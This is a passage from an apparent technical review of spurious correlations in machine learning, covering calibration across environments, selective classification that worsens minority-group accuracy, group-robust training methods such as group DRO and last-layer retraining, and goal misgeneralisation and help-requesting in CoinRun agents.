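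 The same paper also points out that the method checks only a list of groups chosen beforehand.

The data used for these corrections may also be more useful for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which some models trained for ordinary calibration on all the data were better multicalibrated than models trained with part of the data held back for the correction step.

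### Calibration in several environments

In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) call for classifiers to be calibrated in each of several environments, such as hospitals. Suppose a classifier gives some patients in two hospitals a 90% probability of illness, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other. The features behind that prediction then relate to illness differently in the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on a spurious correlation.

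Let f(X) be the classifier's probability for input X, Y the label (1 or 0) and E the environment. Calibration in every environment e means that

average of Y, given f(X) = v and E = e, equals v

for every value v that occurs there. Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if this average is the same in all environments, even if it is not v. They prove that a classifier calibrated in every environment is invariant. Conversely, one fixed adjustment of an invariant classifier's output makes it calibrated in every environment, without raising its squared error in any of them.

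The background classifier fails this test if the correlation varies. If background and label agree 95% of the time in one region and 80% in another, its confidence of 95% is right in the first region and 15 points too high in the second. A classifier that used only the bird's shape could be calibrated in both regions, as long as shape and label had the same relation in each.

Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result for normally distributed features. Suppose the means and covariances of d spurious features vary between environments, while the core features behave the same everywhere. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than 2d environments, and those environments differ enough from one another, its weights on the spurious features must all be zero. Almost every possible choice of environments differs enough to meet this condition.

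This is consistent with the lemma of Ming and colleagues, which applies when there are no more environments than spurious features. In the earlier example, which has two of each, the classifier would be calibrated in both environments. The theorem would require at least five environments, although a third could be enough to expose this classifier's reliance on the background. If the waterbird means were (−1, 0) in that third environment, the classifier's combination of the two background features would have mean −0.6 and would usually point to the wrong class.

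The theorem assumes unlimited data, and the analysis also assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the environment does not directly affect the label. Using the backgrounds as environments breaks the last assumption, since 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds but only 5% of those on land are. The background classifier would then be calibrated in both environments even though it relies on the background. The environments have to be places where the strength of the correlation between background and label differs, such as separate survey regions.

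### Does training for calibration improve accuracy elsewhere?

Wald and colleagues tested three ways to use this idea on networks that had already been trained. "Naive calibration" pools the validation data from all environments and fits isotonic regression, a step function that maps old probabilities to new ones without reversing their order. "Robust calibration" fits the same kind of function but minimises the squared error in the worst environment. The third method, CLOvE, continues training the network's top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment:

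(1/m²) · Σ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) · k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs among the m examples. Example i has confidence pᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function k is large when two confidences are similar. If a model is usually wrong at 95% confidence, most of the products at that level are positive and the penalty is high. The ordinary loss is still needed because a classifier that always outputs the overall class frequency can also be perfectly calibrated.

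The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over four runs, for networks that began with standard training. The Camelyon17 task is to detect tumour tissue in images from an unseen hospital. The FMoW task is to classify land use in satellite images, and its column shows accuracy in the worst unseen region.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.7 ± 14.4 | 32.6 ± 1.6 |
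| Naive calibration | 71.2 ± 8.9 | 33.1 ± 2.1 |
| Robust calibration | 71.2 ± 8.6 | 37.2 ± 3.5 |
| CLOvE | 75.8 ± 4.9 | 44.2 ± 1.8 |

The gain from CLOvE is clear on FMoW, but on Camelyon17 it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 7.6 points. Isotonic regression cannot change how the model ranks images, so on a two-class task like Camelyon17 it can change accuracy only by moving the cut-off between the classes. The gain from naive calibration there is therefore not evidence that the network relies less on spurious features. Wald and colleagues treat their theorems as motivation for the methods rather than a full justification, and they expect failure cases to exist.

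### Are group-robust models better calibrated?

The answer differs between datasets. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and measured both ECE and worst-group accuracy. The table shows standard training and two group-robust methods. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high error, and DFR retrains the last layer on group-balanced data. In CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or not. All values are percentages or percentage points.

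| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 12.9 ± 1.7 |
| | Group DRO | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 9.1 ± 2.2 |
| | DFR | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 7.1 ± 0.6 |
| CelebA | Standard | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 3.3 ± 0.5 |
| | Group DRO | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 8.0 ± 0.9 |
| | DFR | 90.4 ± 0.1 | 8.9 ± 0.1 |
| CivilComments | Standard | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 8.1 ± 0.2 |
| | Group DRO | 70.6 ± 1.2 | 12.2 ± 0.9 |
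| | DFR | 69.6 ± 0.2 | 16.6 ± 0.3 |

Both group-robust methods have a lower ECE than standard training on Waterbirds and a higher one on CelebA and CivilComments. The makeup of the test sets probably explains much of the difference between the two image datasets. Half of the birds in the Waterbirds test set are on the unusual background, so a model that relies less on the background makes fewer confident errors. The CelebA test set has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set, and only 13% of the people in it are blond. Training that gives blond men extra weight can make a model label too many people blond. Only 61.5% of the people that the group DRO model labels blond are blond, compared with 76.4% for standard training.

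Yang and colleagues describe ECE as negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy and call this a trade-off. But a lower ECE is better, so a negative correlation would mean that calibration and worst-group accuracy improve together, as they do on Waterbirds. In the table's CelebA and CivilComments results, calibration gets worse as worst-group accuracy improves.

These figures are calculated over each whole test set, so a small group can have almost no effect on them. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the CelebA test images, so they could add at most 0.9 points to the ECE even if a model were fully confident and wrong about all of them. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the standard model's ECE of 3.3 points about its confidence on blond men, more than a third of whom it misclassifies. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, has the lowest CelebA ECE in the comparison, at 2.5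 points, but its worst-group accuracy is only 57.8%.

Choosing a model by its overall ECE is risky. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training without group labels. Stopping at the lowest validation ECE gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average over the 12 datasets, 17.9 points below the best available. When they stopped at the highest accuracy on the worst class, the gap was only 2.4 points. Wald and colleagues had more success on coloured digits when they averaged ECE over separate training environments. Across 300 models, this average had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy on data in which the link between colour and label was reversed. They also recommend considering only models above a minimum accuracy, which rules out calibrated but useless ones.

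### Measuring calibration within each group

A more direct measure is the highest ECE in any single group, which *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calls MaxECE. For the background classifier with an overall ECE of zero, MaxECE over the majority and minority groups is 95 points.

Recent studies have found such differences between demographic groups, although these groups are not defined by a spurious feature and a label. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measured how far the average confidence of a model based on decision trees exceeded its accuracy in each group. The gap ranged from 1.7 percentage points for one group to 11.6 for Hispanic respondents with a college education. The model's confidence hardly reflected how much harder some groups were to predict. In the nine groups with the smallest gaps, average confidence stayed between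 56% and 58.2%, while accuracy ranged from 48.2% to 54.8%.

Calibration error is also hard to measure reliably in small groups. If the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set were spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin would hold 12 images. At an accuracy of 63%, chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 11 points between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have a large ECE.

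*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that a measured calibration gap between groups can depend heavily on the sample. On a public subsample of eICU, a database of intensive-care records, calibration was far worse for African American patients than for the comparison group. On the full sample, the gap was much smaller but remained.

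## What happens when low confidence decides whether to abstain or ask for help?

A model that abstains when its confidence is low usually becomes more accurate on average, but it can become less accurate on a minority group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) found that on CelebA, the more confident a standard classifier was about images in its worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. An agent that asks for help when it is unsure can ask too late. In a video game, an agent that had learned the wrong goal mostly asked for help after it had already missed the right one, and asking at random moments worked better.

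### Accuracy-coverage curves

Coverage is the share of inputs that a model labels instead of abstaining. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and an accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate the remaining labels are at each coverage level. Jones and colleagues drew a separate curve for each group but used the same threshold for all groups, because the model does not receive the group as an input. The table shows the results for the worst group in five datasets after standard training, with softmax confidence as the score.

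| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or other hair | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Rises slightly, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in a chest X-ray | Support device, such as a chest tube | Rises slightly, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comment | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
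| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Negation words | Rises slowly |

The X-ray task shows why the worst group can matter most. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, including those not yet diagnosed or treated.

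Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more often, so an engineer who looked only at the average would conclude that abstaining worked. On MultiNLI the worst group also improved, but less than the others. When the model abstained on half of all examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the second worst.

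Monte Carlo dropout, a different confidence score, gave similar results. It repeats a prediction several times with random parts of the network switched off, and treats a large spread between the outputs as low confidence. The worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds dropped more noticeably with this score than with softmax confidence, though.

### Why abstaining can lower a group's accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these curves using each image's margin. For two classes, the margin is half the log-odds of the correct label, so it is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Its absolute value is the model's confidence. A probability of 50% for the predicted class gives a confidence of 0, 73% gives 0.5 and 90% gives 1.1. At a threshold of 1.1, the model answers correctly on images with margins above 1.1, answers incorrectly on images with margins below −1.1, and abstains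 on the rest.

Suppose a wildlife survey has 1,000 bird photographs with the margins below. The numbers are invented.

| Background | Below −1.1 | −1.1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (900 images) | 2 | 8 | 10 | 60 | 190 | 630 |
| Unusual (100 images) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

On the unusual background, the model gets 60 images wrong and 40 right. Half of the wrong answers are very confident, because the background supports them. Only a quarter of the right answers are very confident, because the bird's shape has to outweigh the background. Raising the confidence threshold for answering therefore removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

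| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background | Accuracy, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.8% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| 73% | 90.5% | 98.8% | 33.3% | 93.4% |
| 90% | 67.2% | 99.7% | 25.0% | 95.2% |

At the 90% threshold, abstaining reduces the number of errors on the unusual background from 60 to 30, but it also reduces the number of correct labels from 40 to 10. The model is then wrong on three out of four of the images it still labels there, even though overall accuracy rises to 95.2%, which makes the system look more trustworthy. The unusual background also accounts for 30 of the 32 remaining errors, or 94%, compared with 75% before the model abstained.

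### When accuracy falls at every threshold

Let F(m) be the share of a group's images with a margin of m or less, and let f be the density of the margins. At threshold τ, the model labels a share 1 − F(τ) of the group correctly and a share F(−τ) wrongly, so its accuracy on the group is

A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / [1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)]

A slightly higher threshold removes some right and some wrong labels. Accuracy increases if it removes the wrong ones at a higher proportional rate:

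f(−τ) / F(−τ) > f(τ) / [1 − F(τ)]

Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy moves in the same direction at every threshold if the margin distribution meets two conditions:

- It is symmetric about its mean μ.
- It is "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of F is a concave function for all margins up to the mean. Normal distributions have this property, and so do some distributions with two peaks.

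Under these conditions, if the model gets at least half of the group right without abstaining, abstaining more never lowers its accuracy on that group. If it gets less than half right, abstaining more never raises its accuracy.

The proof compares the two sides of the inequality. Left-log-concavity means that f/F shrinks as the margin increases towards the mean. By symmetry, the right-hand side equals f/F at 2μ − τ. If the model gets most of the group wrong, μ is negative, so this point lies to the left of −τ. The right-hand side is then larger, so correct labels disappear faster than incorrect ones. Small thresholds need a separate step because −τ can lie above the mean.

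The second condition excludes many heavy-tailed distributions. For example, if the margins follow a Cauchy distribution with centre 1 and scale 1, accuracy is 75% without abstention, rises to 77% at a threshold of 1, and falls to 55% at a threshold of 10. It falls because, far from the centre, wrong answers are almost as common as right ones.

The theorem fits the CelebA result, since the model got less than half of the worst group right at full coverage. But standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% on CelebA in *Change is Hard*, and the theorem would predict an improvement for a model like that if the margins met its conditions.

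Waterbirds does not meet these conditions. The model got more than half of the worst group right, but the margins had a skewness of −0.30, which indicates a longer tail of confident errors. Jones and colleagues also prove that skew towards confident right answers preserves a rising curve, and skew towards confident errors preserves a falling one. On Waterbirds, the accuracy and the skew have opposing effects, so neither result predicts the curve.

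### Abstaining can widen the gap even when every group improves

A fairer comparison is with how accurate the model would be on the worst group if its abstentions did not depend on the group. Jones and colleagues construct a "group-agnostic reference" that makes as many correct and wrong predictions as the real classifier at each threshold, but keeps the same share of correct predictions in every group, and the same share of wrong ones. In the invented example, the 90% threshold keeps 640 of the 920 correct predictions (70%) and 32 of the 80 wrong ones (40%). Applying these shares to the unusual background would leave about 28 correct predictions and 24 wrong ones, an accuracy of 54%, compared with the actual 25%.

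Nobody could use this reference in practice, because it requires the true labels. It is still a modest standard, and the real classifiers fell well short of it on the worst group.

The theory suggests that this standard is hard to meet. If the model gets more than half of both the worst group and the remaining images right, it can match the reference at every threshold only if

f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ (1 − A_others) / (1 − A_worst)

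Here f(0) is the density of images on which the model is undecided, and each A is an accuracy at full coverage. If the error rate is 35% in the worst group and 5% elsewhere, the density of undecided images must be at least seven times as high in the worst group. But a model that relies on a spurious feature makes many of its errors confidently, and those errors do not add to that density.

A stronger result is that selective classification does no better than the reference at any threshold if the two margin distributions are log-concave and have the same shape, with the worst group's shifted towards wrong answers. The X-ray margins roughly follow this pattern.

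### Abstaining after group-robust training

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with group DRO, a group-robust method. Worst-group accuracy now rose as coverage fell on all five datasets, at a rate similar to the group-agnostic reference, though small gaps from the reference remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The worst group's margins became much more similar to the average, which explains why a single threshold worked better across groups.

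There were a few exceptions at low coverage. On MultiNLI, accuracy dropped in two groups when the model was labelling less than 1% of their examples. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from these groups and judged that 17 had the wrong label in the dataset. So some of the confident predictions counted as errors were correct.

On the image datasets, the group DRO models used a lower learning rate and much stronger weight decay, as well as a different loss. The weight decay was 1,000 times as strong on CelebA and 10,000 times as strong on Waterbirds. Strong weight decay can limit confidence by itself, so it may explain part of the improvement. The two text datasets provide a cleaner comparison because both kinds of model used the same learning rate and weight decay. Group DRO also needs group labels for the training data, which many projects do not have.

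### An agent that runs past the coin

Similar errors occur in agents, which choose a sequence of actions instead of a single label. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens the actions that lead to reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and collecting it ends the level.

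Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Here the coin corresponds to a core feature and the right-hand end of the level to a spurious one.

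The correlation was perfect in training, so the agent had no exceptions to learn from. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Yet networks trained on Waterbirds still rely on the background, even though 5% of the training images are exceptions. One possible reason is that CoinRun generates varied levels, which are harder to memorise than Waterbirds' 240 fixed exceptions.

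The agent's training method, PPO, trains an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts future reward. Across 950 game images, the critic's prediction depended strongly on how close the character was to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A drop in predicted reward would therefore not be a reliable sign that something is wrong.

The actor did not follow the critic either. In one test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

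*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that developers can find levels where the two goals differ and train on them. It notes that a different approach may be necessary if no such levels are available before deployment, and cites an experiment in asking for help as an example.

### When does the agent ask for help?

For *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one CoinRun agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second, the "expert", on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, it took the expert's action for that one step. They tested each method on 1,000 levels.

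Five of the signals came from the agent's probabilities for its next action. It asked for help when one of these numbers was too low, or when the entropy was too high:

- the highest action probability
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action it had chosen
- the logit of that action
- the entropy of all the action probabilities

All five led to more coins than playing without help, even when the agent rarely asked, and there was no significant difference between them.

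However, the agent mostly asked for help too late, at the right-hand wall after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have noticed at the wall that the expected reward was missing. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so standing at the wall without a coin was unfamiliar.

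The rate of help requests is further evidence that moving the coin did not make the agent less confident overall. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds for asking at percentiles of the scores from the training levels. A threshold that would have triggered a request on 20% of training steps also triggered one on about 20% of steps in the new levels. The agent would have asked more often if its confidence had dropped overall.

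They also tried Deep SVDD, a feature-based detector that maps familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and treats distance from the centre as a sign that something is unusual. On raw game images it did only slightly better than the action-based signals, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. It did clearly better on the agent's internal representation, but the agent asked for help throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

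Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than the action-based signals and about as well as the detectors. Gains over playing without help therefore don't by themselves show that a signal is informative, because even uninformative requests increase the number of coins by replacing the misdirected agent's actions with the expert's. Random requests probably helped more than the action-based signals because they also came early in the level, when the expert could still steer the character towards the coin.

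### Does the agent's representation include the coin?

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on levels with randomly placed coins. At every step, each controller chose between the agent's action and the expert's. One received the game image and the other received the agent's internal representation. These controllers are not a practical solution because training them requires access to the conditions the agent will face after deployment.

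| Controller's input | Requests when a coin was visible | Requests when no coin was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

Both controllers did far better than requesting help at random. The image controller asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The other controller mostly asked near ledges, where the coin often was, whether or not a coin was in view. Timing requests well therefore required experience of the new levels, but did not always require recognising the coin.

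Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation does not include the coin. If so, no confidence score or detector based on that representation could react to a misplaced coin. The results support only a weaker claim, because the information may be present but too hard for a controller to extract. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if it could not see the coin, so it must have responded to the coin a little. However, their agent was a different network and may have learned a different representation.

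### Later experiments with agents

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested 23 methods for requesting help in 19 environments. These included grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The agent never met the expert during training, and each step under the expert's control had a cost. The reward for such a step was

r = R − α·R̄

where R is the reward from the environment, R̄ the expert's average reward per step and α a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1, handing over every step earns about zero on average. The study scored each method over a range of values of α, so a method could not win just by asking constantly.

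Engineers also have to choose a threshold before they know what the new conditions will be like. Danesh and colleagues addressed this by having a half-trained agent ask a fully trained one for help on familiar tasks. Methods that used these trials to choose their settings performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

No method was best in more than three environments, and requesting help at random again did surprisingly well. Scores based on logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun experiment. Controllers trained on the test conditions did much better than the practical methods in many environments. In one box-packing robot task, the weakest of these controllers scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best practical method.

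These results provide little evidence about spurious goals. The study includes CoinRun, but it changes the levels from easy to hard rather than the coin's position from fixed to random. An agent that struggles with a difficult jump may well be unsure which action to take, unlike one that runs confidently past a coin. Neither study tested disagreement between separately trained agents as a signal.

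Some language-model agents use rules for requesting help that would respond late to errors caused by spurious correlations. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent counts a sub-task as failed when it takes too many steps, and asks for help after more than three failures in a row. This limit is meant to balance task success against the burden on people. An agent that completed the wrong sub-task within the allowed steps would not count it as a failure, so the rule would not prompt it to ask for help.

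Other methods assess the request itself before the agent acts. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent rate how much the user left unspecified, from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in the next action. If the rating reaches a threshold, the agent must ask for clarification. This can catch a vague instruction even when the agent is sure how to carry out one interpretation of it. But "Collect the coin" is not vague, so the rating would probably stay low for an agent that had learned to run to the right.

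Training agents to ask may be more promising than applying a threshold to an existing score. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward well-targeted questions, and reports that agents became better at asking and that this carried over to a different kind of task. It also notes that the usual training rewards do not penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. But its tasks involve ambiguous or incomplete requests, so the result does not show that such training would make an agent ask for help when the request is clear and the agent has learned the wrong goal from a spurious feature.

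Even with a good confidence signal, an agent has to choose between acting, gathering more information and asking for help. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, treats this choice as an open problem. It argues that a level of uncertainty that is acceptable before a reversible action can be unacceptable before an irreversible one.

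## Does training for the worst group remove the confident errors?

Training for the worst group removes most of the errors in the groups where the spurious feature is misleading. On Waterbirds, standard training usually gets 60% to 75% of the worst group right, and the best group-robust methods get over 90%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rises from below 50% to almost 90%. However, these methods need someone to identify the spurious feature and label it in at least some images, and they often cause new errors in the majority groups. Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't mean that a confidence threshold would catch the remaining errors.

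### How group DRO works

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training images in group g. The worst group can change from one training step to the next, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g and rewrite the objective as

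minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q_g · L_g(θ)

The weights are at least zero and add up to one. Both objectives have the same solution, because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group at random, then draw an image from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
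3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the image, multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 and 2. If the losses stay fixed and η = 0.1, ten updates to every group's weight would raise the last group's weight from 25% to 66% and lower the first two to 9% each.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that the gap between their own version's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

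### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

With the usual training settings, group DRO helped only partly on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
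| One pass over the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With the usual settings, the networks memorised the minority images, and both methods got at least 99.9% of the training images right in every group. The training loss was close to zero for every group, so a model that was nearly optimal for the average was also nearly optimal for the worst group.

Strong weight decay or a short training run prevents the network from fitting every training image, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With strong weight decay, standard training got only 35.7% of the worst Waterbirds group right in the training set, because errors on the group's few dozen images hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO got 97.5% right. Strong regularisation therefore lowers accuracy on the minority group under standard training and raises it under group DRO.

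The model still overfits small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with strong weight decay, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant. At C = 2, the best value they found for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

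### Reweighting and subsampling

A simpler approach is to balance the groups before training. Reweighting draws images from every group with equal probability, so images from rare groups appear more often. Subsampling randomly discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. Both methods remove the correlation between background and label from the data the network trains on.

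Reweighting is like group DRO with the group weights fixed at equal values. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO. For other losses, such weights may not exist, and even if they do, finding them is no easier than solving the original problem. Equal weights can also be a poor choice when some groups are harder to fit than others. On MultiNLI, a sentence-comparison task, reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO.

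Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling depends much less on regularisation than reweighting or group DRO does. With only weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by an average of 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling.

One possible reason is that, on linearly separable data, a linear model trained without regularisation approaches the max-margin classifier. Extra copies of an image don't change that classifier, so reweighting makes no difference in the long run. Subsampling can change it because it removes many of the majority images that determine the boundary.

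### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, start from a network that has already had standard training. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Take a small set of images that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from every group.
2. Freeze every layer except the last and compute the internal representation h(x) of each image.
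3. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to these representations by logistic regression.

With labels y of +1 and −1, the new weights w and constant b minimise

(1/n) · Σ log[1 + exp(−yᵢ · (w·h(xᵢ) + b))] + λ · Σ |w_j|

The second term is a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. It matters because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced set of all four groups has only 532. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer ten times, each time on a different balanced subset, and average the weights.

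The next table compares the methods, with all values in per cent. The averages weight each group by its share of the training set. Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy.

| Study | Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard | 63.7 | 97.0 | 47.8 | 94.9 |
| | Reweighting | 88.0 | 95.1 | 83.3 | 92.9 |
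| | Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Standard | 85.5 | – | 79.7 | – |
| | Reweighting | 87.6 | – | 84.3 | – |
| | Subsampling | 89.1 | – | 85.6 | – |
| | Group DRO | 87.1 | – | 86.9 | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Standard | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Worst-group accuracy for standard training differs between studies by more than 20 points on Waterbirds and 30 on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for each method, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Standard training was then only 3.6 points behind subsampling on Waterbirds. Part of the advantage that other studies report for group-robust methods may therefore come from less thorough tuning of standard training.

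### The network had learned the core features

Last-layer retraining works, which implies that standard training had already produced usable features for the bird's shape. The old last layer gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by training networks at different correlation strengths and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey.

| Share of training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
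|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, which fits the earlier account of how the evidence adds up.

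These networks had been trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so they probably learned some bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit on top and a harder picture below. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the lower pictures well when they showed digits or clothing, but not when they showed the cars and trucks that Shah and colleagues had used in their experiments on simplicity bias. When the halves agreed in only 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the cars and trucks too.

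A network can also lose the features before they reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each layer contributes to shortcut learning on datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA, and concluded that repairs aimed at particular layers should depend on the dataset and the type of network.

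### Which errors remain?

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report accuracy for each Waterbirds group before and after last-layer retraining in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* The last two columns convert their results into errors per 1,000 images for a wildlife survey with the same mix of groups as the training set.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors before | Errors after |
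|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% | 3.2 | 32.4 |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| All | | | 19.2 | 47.5 |

Retraining halves the errors in the minority groups but more than doubles the total. Most of the new errors are landbirds on land, which the background used to help the model classify. However, on the Waterbirds test set, where backgrounds are balanced, the total falls from about 511 errors to 375. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how common the minority groups are where the model is used and how serious their errors are.

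The new errors may be less confident than the old ones, because the background no longer adds strong evidence for the wrong class. Accuracy figures cannot confirm this, but the earlier abstention experiments are more encouraging, since accuracy on the worst group rose as group DRO models abstained more.

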